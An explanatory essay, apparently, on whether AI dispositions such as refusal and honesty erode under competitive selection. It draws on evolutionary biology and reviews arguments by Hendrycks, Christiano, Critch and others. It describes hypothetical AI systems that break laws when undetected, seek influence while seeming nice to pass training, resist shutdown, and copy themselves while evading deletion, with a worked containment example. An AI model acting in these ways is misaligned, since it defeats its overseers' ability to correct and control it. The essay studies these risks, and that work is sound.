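# Can trained dispositions erode when market competition does the selecting?

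## Selection, training and what makes a disposition last

AI developers train their systems to have certain dispositions, or stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations. For example, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually decline to explain how to make a nerve agent because their developers trained them to refuse. Honesty and acceptance of human correction are also dispositions of this sort. Training can produce such dispositions, but whether they last through many later versions depends on how people choose and build those versions.

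Suppose a company sells a model for answering customers' questions and has trained it to refuse harmful requests. The model sometimes also refuses harmless requests that look harmful, which loses the company some sales. The company offers several variants, drops those that sell badly and builds next year's range on those that sell well. If variants that refuse less sell slightly better, refusal becomes a little rarer with each round, even though nobody at the company has decided to make the product less safe. How far this goes depends on how many sales are lost and on whether anyone with a say, such as a regulator or a large customer, insists on refusals. It also depends on whether and how a new version gets its dispositions from an old one.

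Biologists have long studied a similar problem in farm animals, crops and cave fish, and many of their terms also apply to AI. Terms about inheritance apply least well, because a model acquires its dispositions in training, which developers can repeat, change or skip.

### How a model gets its dispositions

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, or "weight", and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The tendency to refuse is spread across the weights rather than written as a rule by a programmer, and engineers have no simple way to transfer it to a model of a different design.

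Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the network predict the next word, or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text. This produces a pretrained model, which can continue text in almost any style but has no settled habit of refusing anything. In fine-tuning, the developer trains that model further on a narrower set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and people or another program score them. The training procedure then shifts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so refusals become rarer if the scorers mark them down.

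A new version can descend from an old one in two ways. The cheaper way is to copy the old weights and fine-tune the copy. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the result as a tree in which the root is a pretrained model and every other model was trained starting from the weights of exactly one parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped such trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations.

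The expensive route is to pretrain a new network from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The new network does not start from the old one's weights, so the developer has to train the habit of refusing into it again.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves.

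Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are general. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more than enough food still undergo natural selection if one divides faster.

The company's product range meets the conditions because its variants refuse requests at different rates, some sell better than others, and next year's variants start from the weights of this year's best sellers. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development as a whole meets them too, though populations can meet them to very different degrees.

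Public models fit the conditions for natural selection unevenly. Some clearly leave more descendants than others. IBM's Granite model has eighteen direct descendants in the tree that Laufer and colleagues drew, and only two of those have descendants of their own. The evidence for heredity is more mixed. Models from one family resemble each other more than random pairs do, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more, on average, than a parent and child do. Ordinary asexual reproduction would give the opposite pattern. Laufer and colleagues infer that models change quickly and in the same direction in many branches at once, for instance from support for many languages towards English only. They compared descriptive data such as licences, languages and tasks, not behaviour, so their result cannot settle whether refusals pass from parent to child. It does suggest that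 many developers, working separately, change their models in similar ways.

### Who or what selects

Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions hold equally well whether or not a breeder picks the parents, but that the difference matters greatly for predicting which traits result.

In artificial selection, people control which individuals reproduce. Darwin distinguished a methodical form, in which a breeder mates animals to reach a goal, from an unconscious form, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to. In blind selection, some variants survive and multiply more than others without anyone choosing or foreseeing the outcome. A safety team selects methodically when it rejects a model variant for helping a tester plan a poisoning. Buyers who prefer the model that refuses less are closer to Darwin's unconscious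 selectors, because they want a useful product and aren't trying to produce a less cautious line of models. Fully blind selection would require something like models that copy themselves from computer to computer without anyone's permission.

Control of reproduction is also the most common test of domestication. Boudry and Friederich use an account in which animals are domesticated while people decide which of them breed, and go feral when they escape that control. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) applies "feral" to free-living organisms that descend mainly from domesticated ancestors. Many of these organisms live in fields and cities rather than in wilderness. They differ from their ancestors in that people no longer deliberately help them reproduce.

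Biologists disagree about whether human control should define domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject control as the test, partly because between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. They would call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment, which includes house cats and excludes horses. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, find this scheme too complicated and doubt that it classifies cats correctly, since Spengler remembers seeing them deep in the forests of upstate New York. The control test is more useful for AI systems, because the disagreement about them is about who decides which versions to copy. But a lineage can be fully domesticated by that test and still be dangerous, since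 people breed some dogs to fight and armies may commission AI systems to kill.

### How a disposition ends

A disposition can disappear because whatever selected for it stops acting. Biologists call the change in selection "relaxed selection", which *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) defines as the weakening or removal of a source of selection that had been important in maintaining a trait. A standard example is animals in lightless caves, where selection no longer maintains eyesight. Selection on the company could relax in the same way if a government repealed the rule that required refusals.

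Once selection for a trait stops, how fast it decays depends largely on how disadvantageous it is. Lahti and colleagues expect a significantly disadvantageous trait to decay fast and a neutral one slowly, though they concede that few people have measured these disadvantages in wild populations. Laboratory work supports their expectation. *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift* reports that bacteria that no longer needed to swim lost the ability over time, and that selection against swimming was most effective in the environments where swimming was most disadvantageous. *What are the costs of learning?* describes a case of slow decay. Researchers bred parasitoid wasps for quick learning over ten generations, then stopped selecting in some lines and selected only occasionally in others. The disadvantages of quick learning were modest, and the selected lines still differed from unselected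 ones at generation 36.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often traits are lost because they are a burden to maintain. The Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution, in a summary of 2025 research on cavefish by Roback and colleagues, concludes that traits decay largely through neutral processes once selection relaxes. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (2026) instead cites growing evidence that selection favours the loss of burdensome traits, even in classic cases such as the eyes of cavefish. Both may be right. Roback and colleagues studied disabling mutations across the genome, most of which may have little effect on the fish's energy use, while an eye uses a lot of energy.

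A new selector may also select against the disposition. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, call this reversed selection and expect it to remove a trait more reliably than relaxed selection does. Male field crickets in Hawaii sing to attract mates, but the song also attracts a parasite. Many males rapidly lost the wing structures that make the sound, though they still move their wings as if singing. The commercial counterpart would be buyers who penalise refusals, or a government customer that demands a model without them.

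Reversed selection is easy to confuse with a disadvantage that a trait always had. Some *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered enzyme that works less well in the nervous system. Lahti and colleagues explain that this kind of disadvantage exists while people are still spraying, but the benefit of resistance outweighs it. When the spraying stops, the existing disadvantage is enough to select against resistance, without any new pressure. If refusals have always lost the company a few customers, repealing the rule that required them exposes the same kind of disadvantage.

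Lastly, designers may replace the whole system. Boudry and Friederich note that AI may advance through replacements and large leaps designed from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small modifications. A disposition can disappear in a single step if designers don't build it into the new system, regardless of its cost or how well it sold.

### Inherited or instilled afresh

Some animal traits are inherited, and others have to develop anew in each animal's life. Moose that grow up where people have exterminated wolves are less watchful than other moose, even if they meet predators as adults. According to Lahti and colleagues, mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become watchful again. The moose had lacked the experience that brings out watchfulness, and one season of losing calves provided it. By contrast, California ground squirrel populations that have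 long lived without rattlesnakes have lost nearly all their resistance to snake venom through evolution, and an encounter with a snake will not restore it.

A model fine-tuned from an older one inherits whatever the new training leaves unchanged, while a model pretrained from scratch inherits nothing through its weights. Developers instead carry over training data, scoring rules, written principles, tests and the experience of staff. Lewontin allowed for this kind of cultural inheritance. It can be deliberate. Anthropic decided in 2026 not to make its Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and wrote in the model's system card (a report on its testing) that the findings would inform the release of future models and their safeguards.

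Cultural inheritance can also be imperfect. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the models responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with the problem by changing the standing instructions its chat service gives the model, and said it was also addressing it in training for future releases. Nothing indicates that buyers wanted the worse responses. The lapse and the repair both happened within one version, which is much more like the moose than the squirrels. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise lists several behaviours it had not seen in earlier models.

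There may be a third channel, between weights and recipes. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can carry traits it does not mention. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers then sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that it can also strengthen related traits in the student.

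Subliminal learning looks like a weak way for aligned dispositions to pass unaided from one generation to the next. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in openly available models when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. In one test, the untrained student named the wolf in about 9% of answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50% of answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were none. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and it is unclear whether LoRA explains that result because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning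 service works. Text that openly contains refusals does teach refusal, as any set of examples would.

### Strength against cost

A small piece of arithmetic shows how cost and selection combine. Let *p* be the share of a population that carries a disposition, so that the odds of carrying it are *p*/(1 − *p*). At 99% the odds are 99 to 1. A selector favours carriers with strength *a*, and the disposition costs them *c*. Each generation multiplies the odds by e^(*a* − *c*), where e is about 2.718, so that after *t* generations:

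odds after *t* generations = starting odds × e^((*a* − *c*)*t*)

This is the textbook model of selection between two types, in different notation. In LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, the multiplier is the ratio of the two types' fitness, or average number of offspring. Barton's (2016) lecture notes on population genetics show that the odds follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a slope equal to the strength of selection.

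How fast a disposition spreads depends only on the difference between *a* and *c*. A disposition with a competitive disadvantage still spreads if someone selects for it strongly enough. At *a* = 0.12 and *c* = 0.10, it spreads exactly as fast as one with no disadvantage and a selector of strength 0.02. If the selector stops, *a* = 0. For the disposition's share to fall from 99% to 1%, its odds must then shrink from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so this takes about 9.19/*c* generations.

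| Cost *c* | Generations from 99% to 90% | From 99% to 50% | From 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 240 | 460 | 919 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 46 | 92 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The University of British Columbia lecture notes *One-Locus Selection Models* give 924 generations for the same change at a 1% advantage. The small discrepancy arises because the notes define 1% as a fitness ratio of 1.01, whose logarithm is slightly below 0.01. Fitness differences near 1 on this logarithmic scale occur in nature. Lewontin reports that one type of evening primrose pollen outdoes another by 2.7 to 1. Unopposed, that advantage would cut the losing gene to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations.

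The decline starts slowly. At a cost of 0.1, the share is still 97% after ten generations, so an inspector who checked only then could easily conclude that the disposition was stable without any selector. A weak selector only delays the decline. With *a* = 0.05 and the same cost, the share takes 184 generations to fall to 1%, instead of 92. If a new selector acts against the disposition with strength 0.1, the fall takes 46 generations.

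When *a* and *c* are both zero, selection does not change the odds, and only copying errors or chance can remove the disposition. If one copy in a thousand loses it and none regain it, half the population will still have it after about 690 generations. Chance alone will eventually make it either universal or extinct in any population of fixed size, but if 99% have it at the start, the probability of extinction is only 1%.

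Retraining can stop competition from eroding a disposition. Suppose that in each generation developers find some of the versions that lack the disposition and train it back into them. If the disposition carries a competitive disadvantage of 0.1, they need to catch only about one such version in ten to keep it from becoming less common, and catching more makes it spread.

Generations are hard to convert into years because AI products have no natural generation. One option is to count each released version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 later that year. At four versions a year, 92 generations take 23 years. If a generation is instead a buyer's monthly decision to renew or switch, they take less than eight years, and for programs that copied themselves every hour, they would take about four days. The disadvantage of a disposition must be measured over the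 same period as the generation. If a disposition loses a product a tenth of its customers in a year, it loses far fewer in a month, so using the yearly loss in the monthly calculation would exaggerate the speed of decline about twelvefold.

It is unclear even what to count as the thing being selected. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Buyers can therefore favour or reject refusals that come partly from safeguards outside the network.

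The arithmetic also assumes that the strength and the cost stay constant, that the disposition is either present or absent, and that nothing passes between lineages. Real models vary in how often they refuse, and companies copy each other's methods freely. A disposition may also survive because it depends on the same mechanisms as a useful trait, which Lahti and colleagues call buttressing pleiotropy. If the training that makes a model refuse also makes it follow instructions better, buyers who care only about instructions will keep both. The formula also treats the population as very large, but only a few companies build the leading models. A single decision at one of them can move the share further than dozens of generations of slow selection. Unlike natural selection, developers can also look ahead, and one that sees refusals becoming rarer can start selecting for them again.

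## The case that competition wears aligned dispositions away

Several researchers expect competition to remove aligned dispositions for the same reason that it removes other traits that put their holders at a disadvantage. In a 2002 paper quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the possibility that "our core values are eroded by evolutionary development". He wrote that this erosion might be slow, but that decisions in the near term could determine whether it happens at all. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he considered how competition could remove traits that people value but that don't help their holders compete. In 2014 he described an extreme case, a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised away human consciousness, and called it a "Disneyland with no children".

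The argument applies only to traits that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage, so a love of music is at risk only if people without it do better. Even then, the loss can be slow. Bostrom (2009) observes that people's present reproductive instincts do not maximise how many descendants they have, and that biological evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour. Humans can therefore keep disadvantageous values for a very long time. AI systems have less of this protection because developers can release several versions in a year.

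A disposition that costs a company money can disappear from the market in two ways. The company that sells a model for answering customers' questions might release versions that each refuse a little less, which is a loss within a lineage. Or its models might stay just as cautious while buyers leave for a rival whose models never refused much, so that one lineage displaces another. Refusals become rarer in the market either way. The company can reverse a loss within its own lineage by retraining its models, but preventing displacement requires someone to restrain the rival or reduce what caution costs the company.

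### Why selection would favour selfish systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Natural selection can act on AI development only if it meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential success. Hendrycks expects plenty of variation, because armies, companies and private users want different things and because a group of different models usually predicts better than a single model. Heredity can come from reused data and designs as well as from copied weights, and companies also imitate their rivals' successful products. Systems spread if they are cheap and accurate, but also if they only appear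 useful or are awkward to switch off because a business has come to depend on them.

If the conditions are met, some selection occurs, but Hendrycks treats its strength as a separate question. He expects selection to be strong if AI systems change quickly, if many different ones exist, or if companies or countries compete intensely. Few companies build leading models, which suggests limited variety, although Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million models, which suggests more.

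Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A chatbot so charming that its users protest when its maker wants to retire it is selfish in this sense. A program that does a task well enough to put people out of work is often selfish too. Selection favours selfishness almost automatically under such a broad definition, and some of this selfishness is what customers pay for. The alarming conclusion requires the narrower claim that deception, the pursuit of power and disregard for rules help systems spread.

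Hendrycks argues that competition erodes aligned dispositions because it favours AI systems with fewer restrictions. Suppose one company tells its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents usually act alike, but on the rare occasions when an undetected offence would be profitable, only the rival's agent can commit it. Over time the rival earns more, and other companies copy its agent or lose business to it.

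The reasoning is sound if the less scrupulous agent judges the risk of detection well. If it doesn't, fines and lawsuits may make the scrupulous agent the better investment, and some buyers will pay extra for an agent they don't have to watch. Hendrycks does not estimate how often breaking the law would be profitable. The argument therefore establishes the direction of the pressure but not its strength, and the speed of erosion depends on that strength.

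Hendrycks mainly predicts that even if some developers build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. A lineage would lose its own altruistic dispositions later, once AI systems design their successors with little human involvement and a generation might last only minutes. Hendrycks expects the systems least bound by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from those programmers' intentions. At the extreme, systems that can edit their own values would drop every value except their own spread, because any other value would be a handicap. Hendrycks calls this fitness convergence, and it is close to an older worry of Bostrom's.

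Hendrycks also cites history as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models, trained on text, picked up abilities their makers had not foreseen. At each step AI became more capable and harder to understand. This is a clear case of displacement, since a different kind of program replaced those like Deep Blue. But Deep Blue's transparency was part of its design rather than a trained disposition. The history is therefore good evidence that developers will give up a safety property when the alternative works much better, but weak evidence about honesty or refusals, which developers can also train into the new design.

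One objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the selection is artificial. Hendrycks answers that the choice is often only nominal. When a manager picks the most competitive model because a rival would otherwise win, competition effectively determines the choice, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. The whole argument depends on developers and buyers having no real latitude. If they have some, they can select for honesty even when it makes a system less competitive, much as breeders have selected for traits that would be useless in the wild. Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's answer.

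### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed, and sterile worker ants look after the queen's larvae. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that biologists use to explain such behaviour and concludes that most of them would not lead AIs to cooperate with people.

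One is kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. The standard condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is that a helpful trait spreads if

*r* × *B* > *C*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so help between them has to bring more than twice what it costs. Hendrycks's wording reverses the inequality, but the conclusion stands. Between people and AI systems *r* is roughly zero, and no benefit to people is then large enough. Between exact copies of one model *r* is 1, so the same rule favours strong loyalty among the copies. People are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, Hendrycks points out, and that has not done much for cows.

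Reciprocity can lead an animal to help an unrelated one that may return the favour, or to help in order to gain a reputation that makes others helpful. This benefits the helper only while the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could work between people and AI systems of about human ability, but would stop once the systems were far more capable, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Competition between groups would not preserve cooperation with people either if groups made up entirely of AI systems did better than mixed ones.

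Hendrycks also does not count on greater intelligence to make AI systems moral. That would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for people, and a system that knew them would act on them. Any of these may be true, but Hendrycks would not bet humanity's future on all three.

These points apply to systems whose success no longer depends on human decisions. As long as people decide which models to copy, a model gains a great deal by serving them well, even if it is much cleverer than they are. The failure of kinship and reciprocity therefore gives no extra reason to expect people to lose control, though it does mean they could count on little goodwill if they did.

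### Remedies and their price

Hendrycks proposes several remedies. Developers could train a system on objectives drawn from many moral views, by having it simulate a "moral parliament" whose delegates bargain and vote. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions before the agent takes them, and build tools to inspect a network for hidden plans. AI systems could band together against any one of them that sought too much power, as groups of people restrain a would-be tyrant. Governments could regulate AI as the United States regulates aviation, where an agency approves new aircraft before they enter service. Hendrycks also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems persist. Finally, Hendrycks recommends that companies and countries cooperate to remove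 the competitive pressure itself.

Hendrycks considers all of these measures imperfect and recommends using several together. But by the same reasoning, several of the technical measures would themselves put a model at a competitive disadvantage. A model with a conscience that blocks a profitable action is at a disadvantage against a rival without one, and a careful developer can install a conscience only in its own models. Rules that bind all competitors avoid this problem. If Hendrycks is right about how strong the competition is, most of the protection has to come from regulation and international agreement, because they determine whether developers can use the other measures and stay competitive.

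### Erosion without a selfish system

Some authors reach similar conclusions without assuming that any AI system is selfish. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Trial and error works well for persuading someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is soon known, but not for helping that person judge whether the candidate would bring about the society they want. Police can likewise reduce reported crime more easily than they can prevent crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

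The same mechanism could erode honesty. Suppose a developer wants honest answers but scores them by users' approval. The model will tend to flatter users when they can't check its answers and be honest only when they can. If each new version starts from the one that scored best, honesty can decline from version to version, even if the developer has no rivals and nobody decides against honesty. Competition then makes the problem harder to fix, because states that slow down would, Christiano expects, fall behind economically and militarily.

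How bad this gets depends on whether people can keep improving their measures. Instead of relying only on approval, developers can test a model on questions whose answers they know. Christiano grants that such fixes will work for a while, but he argues that the systems will eventually become too complex for people to fix by reasoning. People will then have to find fixes by trial and error, judging them by some other simple measure. This forecast may prove wrong if trustworthy AI systems can do much of the checking.

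*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) emphasizes competition between companies. In its main story, software firms sell an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against human interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

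Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or decline. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Such a process does not depend on who performs which step, so correcting a single company or AI system may not stop it.

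Critch's argument rests on replacement, since a cautious company can keep its AI system's dispositions intact and still lose its place to a less cautious one. The ending of the story is harder to accept, because an AI manager that really served its shareholders would have reason to warn them long before the oxygen ran out. Perhaps the board had told it to stop consulting shareholders because meetings slowed the company down. In that case, the underlying problem is that rival boards could not agree on a slower pace, and regulation could in principle impose one. Critch also describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices, so these systems were not well aligned to begin with. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards, and endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating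 AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through votes, strikes, boycotts and purchases, but mostly because these institutions need people. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly use people's work to produce what people want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. On this account, governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies.

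If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the police, this need would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can pay less attention to their citizens. They add that one institution may not be able to rescue another. A government could tax AI companies and distribute the money, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. All this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

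Kulveit and colleagues describe what biologists would call relaxed selection on institutions. States used to suffer when they neglected their people, and once they no longer do, a state can become less responsive without being replaced by another. They expect companies that keep people in charge to be displaced by companies that don't. Neither prediction requires any AI model to lose an aligned disposition. If they are right, people could lose their influence even if models stayed honest and obedient indefinitely, because the models would be obeying institutions that no longer depended on the public.

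The weakest part of the argument is the claim that institutions respond to citizens more because they need them than because of law or habit. Rentier states are evidence for this claim, but Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that citizens did not earn. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, instead questions their assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. That looks like one of their safer assumptions, given how rapid progress has been since 2025.

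Kulveit and colleagues also describe an unwanted disposition that spread without anyone choosing it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and later models were trained on what they wrote. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, so the disposition passed between lineages through text. The harm has been small, and developers have successfully selected against the persona, which they usually suppress in their public models.

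### When safeguards select for evasion

A developer who notices a disposition eroding can test for it and discard the models that fail, but this favours whatever passes the test. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which responded to emissions tests with software that made its cars cleaner only during tests. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, partly because many offenders behave well when they might be caught.

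Christiano makes a related argument about training, in which the system never had an aligned disposition to erode. Training tries out enormous numbers of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. Some of these might aim at gaining influence, and a system with that aim would also score well, because doing what its trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Giving more power to systems that seem nice would then reward seeming nice.

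The argument depends on how often training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano says he does not know. They may be common because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a model gradually, so it may settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default. He thinks it possible, but less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

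*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*PNAS*, April 2026), considers AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* likens the breeder scenario to the selection that domesticated dogs, cattle, wheat and rice. But The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that breeders could stay in control because they selected for traits such as larger fruit or more milk. Those traits do not help a plant or animal escape human control, whereas AI developers select for reasoning, planning and the ability to work unsupervised, which could help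 a system recognise a test or find a gap in a safeguard.

This is a good reason to expect the farm analogy to understate the danger, though the contrast is imperfect. People have bred sheepdogs to be both clever and obedient, and a more capable model may also understand better what its users want. Selecting for ability does not in itself remove an aligned disposition from a lineage. But if something else removes that disposition, the loss is more dangerous because the people in charge would be trying to control a more capable system.

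In the ecosystem scenario, selection works directly against aligned dispositions, because systems that spread, persist, take resources or evade constraints do better whether or not anybody wants them to. A system that lets people shut it down leaves fewer copies than one that doesn't, so acceptance of correction would probably be among the first dispositions to disappear. Honesty towards users might last longer if it did not interfere with copying. At first, evasive lineages would displace compliant ones, but a compliant lineage could also lose its restraint through changes that happened to help it spread.

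Imperfect containment can speed this up. Suppose a million self-copying programs are loose on the internet, and one of them has a trick for avoiding detection. Each day every program leaves 20 copies in its place. Defenders then delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of those with the trick. The ordinary programs shrink to a fifth of their number each day, while the evasive ones double. After six days there are, on average, 64 of each. The defenders have reduced a million programs to 128, but two weeks later there are about a million again, practically all with the trick.

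HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". The example shows why they set such a high standard, but also that imperfect containment can succeed. The evasive copies would have died out too if the defenders had deleted 96% of them. Containment works as long as defenders can delete even the most evasive programs faster than they multiply. That could be hard to sustain, since evolvable AI could pass on acquired improvements and redesign itself on purpose instead of relying on chance mutations.

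The ecosystem scenario can begin only if AI systems can copy themselves outside human control and their variants pass on whatever helps them evade that control. Current examples of evolving AI do not meet these conditions. According to The Brighter Side of News, developers, benchmarks and test environments mostly shape them, which makes them much closer to the breeder scenario. Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat, for similar reasons.

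## The case that AI systems stay domesticated while people choose the next version

Boudry's reply draws on *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with fellow philosopher Friederich in response to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but argue that whether AI systems turn out selfish or tame depends on who decides which ones to copy, which for now is people.

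### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In his 2009 book, he places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic are a clear case of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because their copies do not vary, and so are empires, because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

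Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to be some distance from the clear cases of natural selection. Hendrycks does not say whether new variants will come mainly from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. Companies also borrow one another's ideas, so AI lineages exchange traits far more than most animal lineages do. Most importantly, designers can foresee some of the effects of a change, and people decide which versions to keep.

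Foresight matters more in choosing variants than in producing them. Plant breeders sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations, but they choose which plants to grow again, so the crop changes in the direction they want.

When AI companies copy one another, AI evolution becomes less Darwinian but no safer. If one company finds that its model sells better when it refuses fewer requests, its rivals can make the same change before they lose many customers.

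### What breeders select for

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's broad sense, which covers dog breeding, to argue that AI systems undergo natural selection. Hendrycks then relies on what happens in the wild, where selection is blind, to argue that the result will be selfish. Wild animals that protect themselves and gather resources leave more offspring in almost any surroundings, so selfishness evolves repeatedly. But people usually kill a dog that attacks them, or at least do not breed from it, so selection has produced meekness and obedience in many breeds.

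Hendrycks sets the distinction aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but the prediction about selfishness depends on it.

The charge is a fair criticism of the inference from wild animals. But it does not rebut Hendrycks's claim that competition leaves developers no real choice, because foresight helps developers little if they cannot act on it.

A charming chatbot spreads because people like it, and this explanation doesn't require it to have a drive to survive. Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that even this chatbot can count as selfish. One could equally say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich find such talk misleading, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears.

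On this account, AI systems are still domesticated because people choose the next version. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Some developers use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate programs and keep the best, but people still decide what to release. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicts that systems that are even slightly better at serving people will multiply.

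They also warn that domestication does not guarantee safety. People created the American Bully XL, for example, yet the dog can endanger its own owner. When people do the selecting, they get more of the traits they select for, whether or not those traits are good for anyone else.

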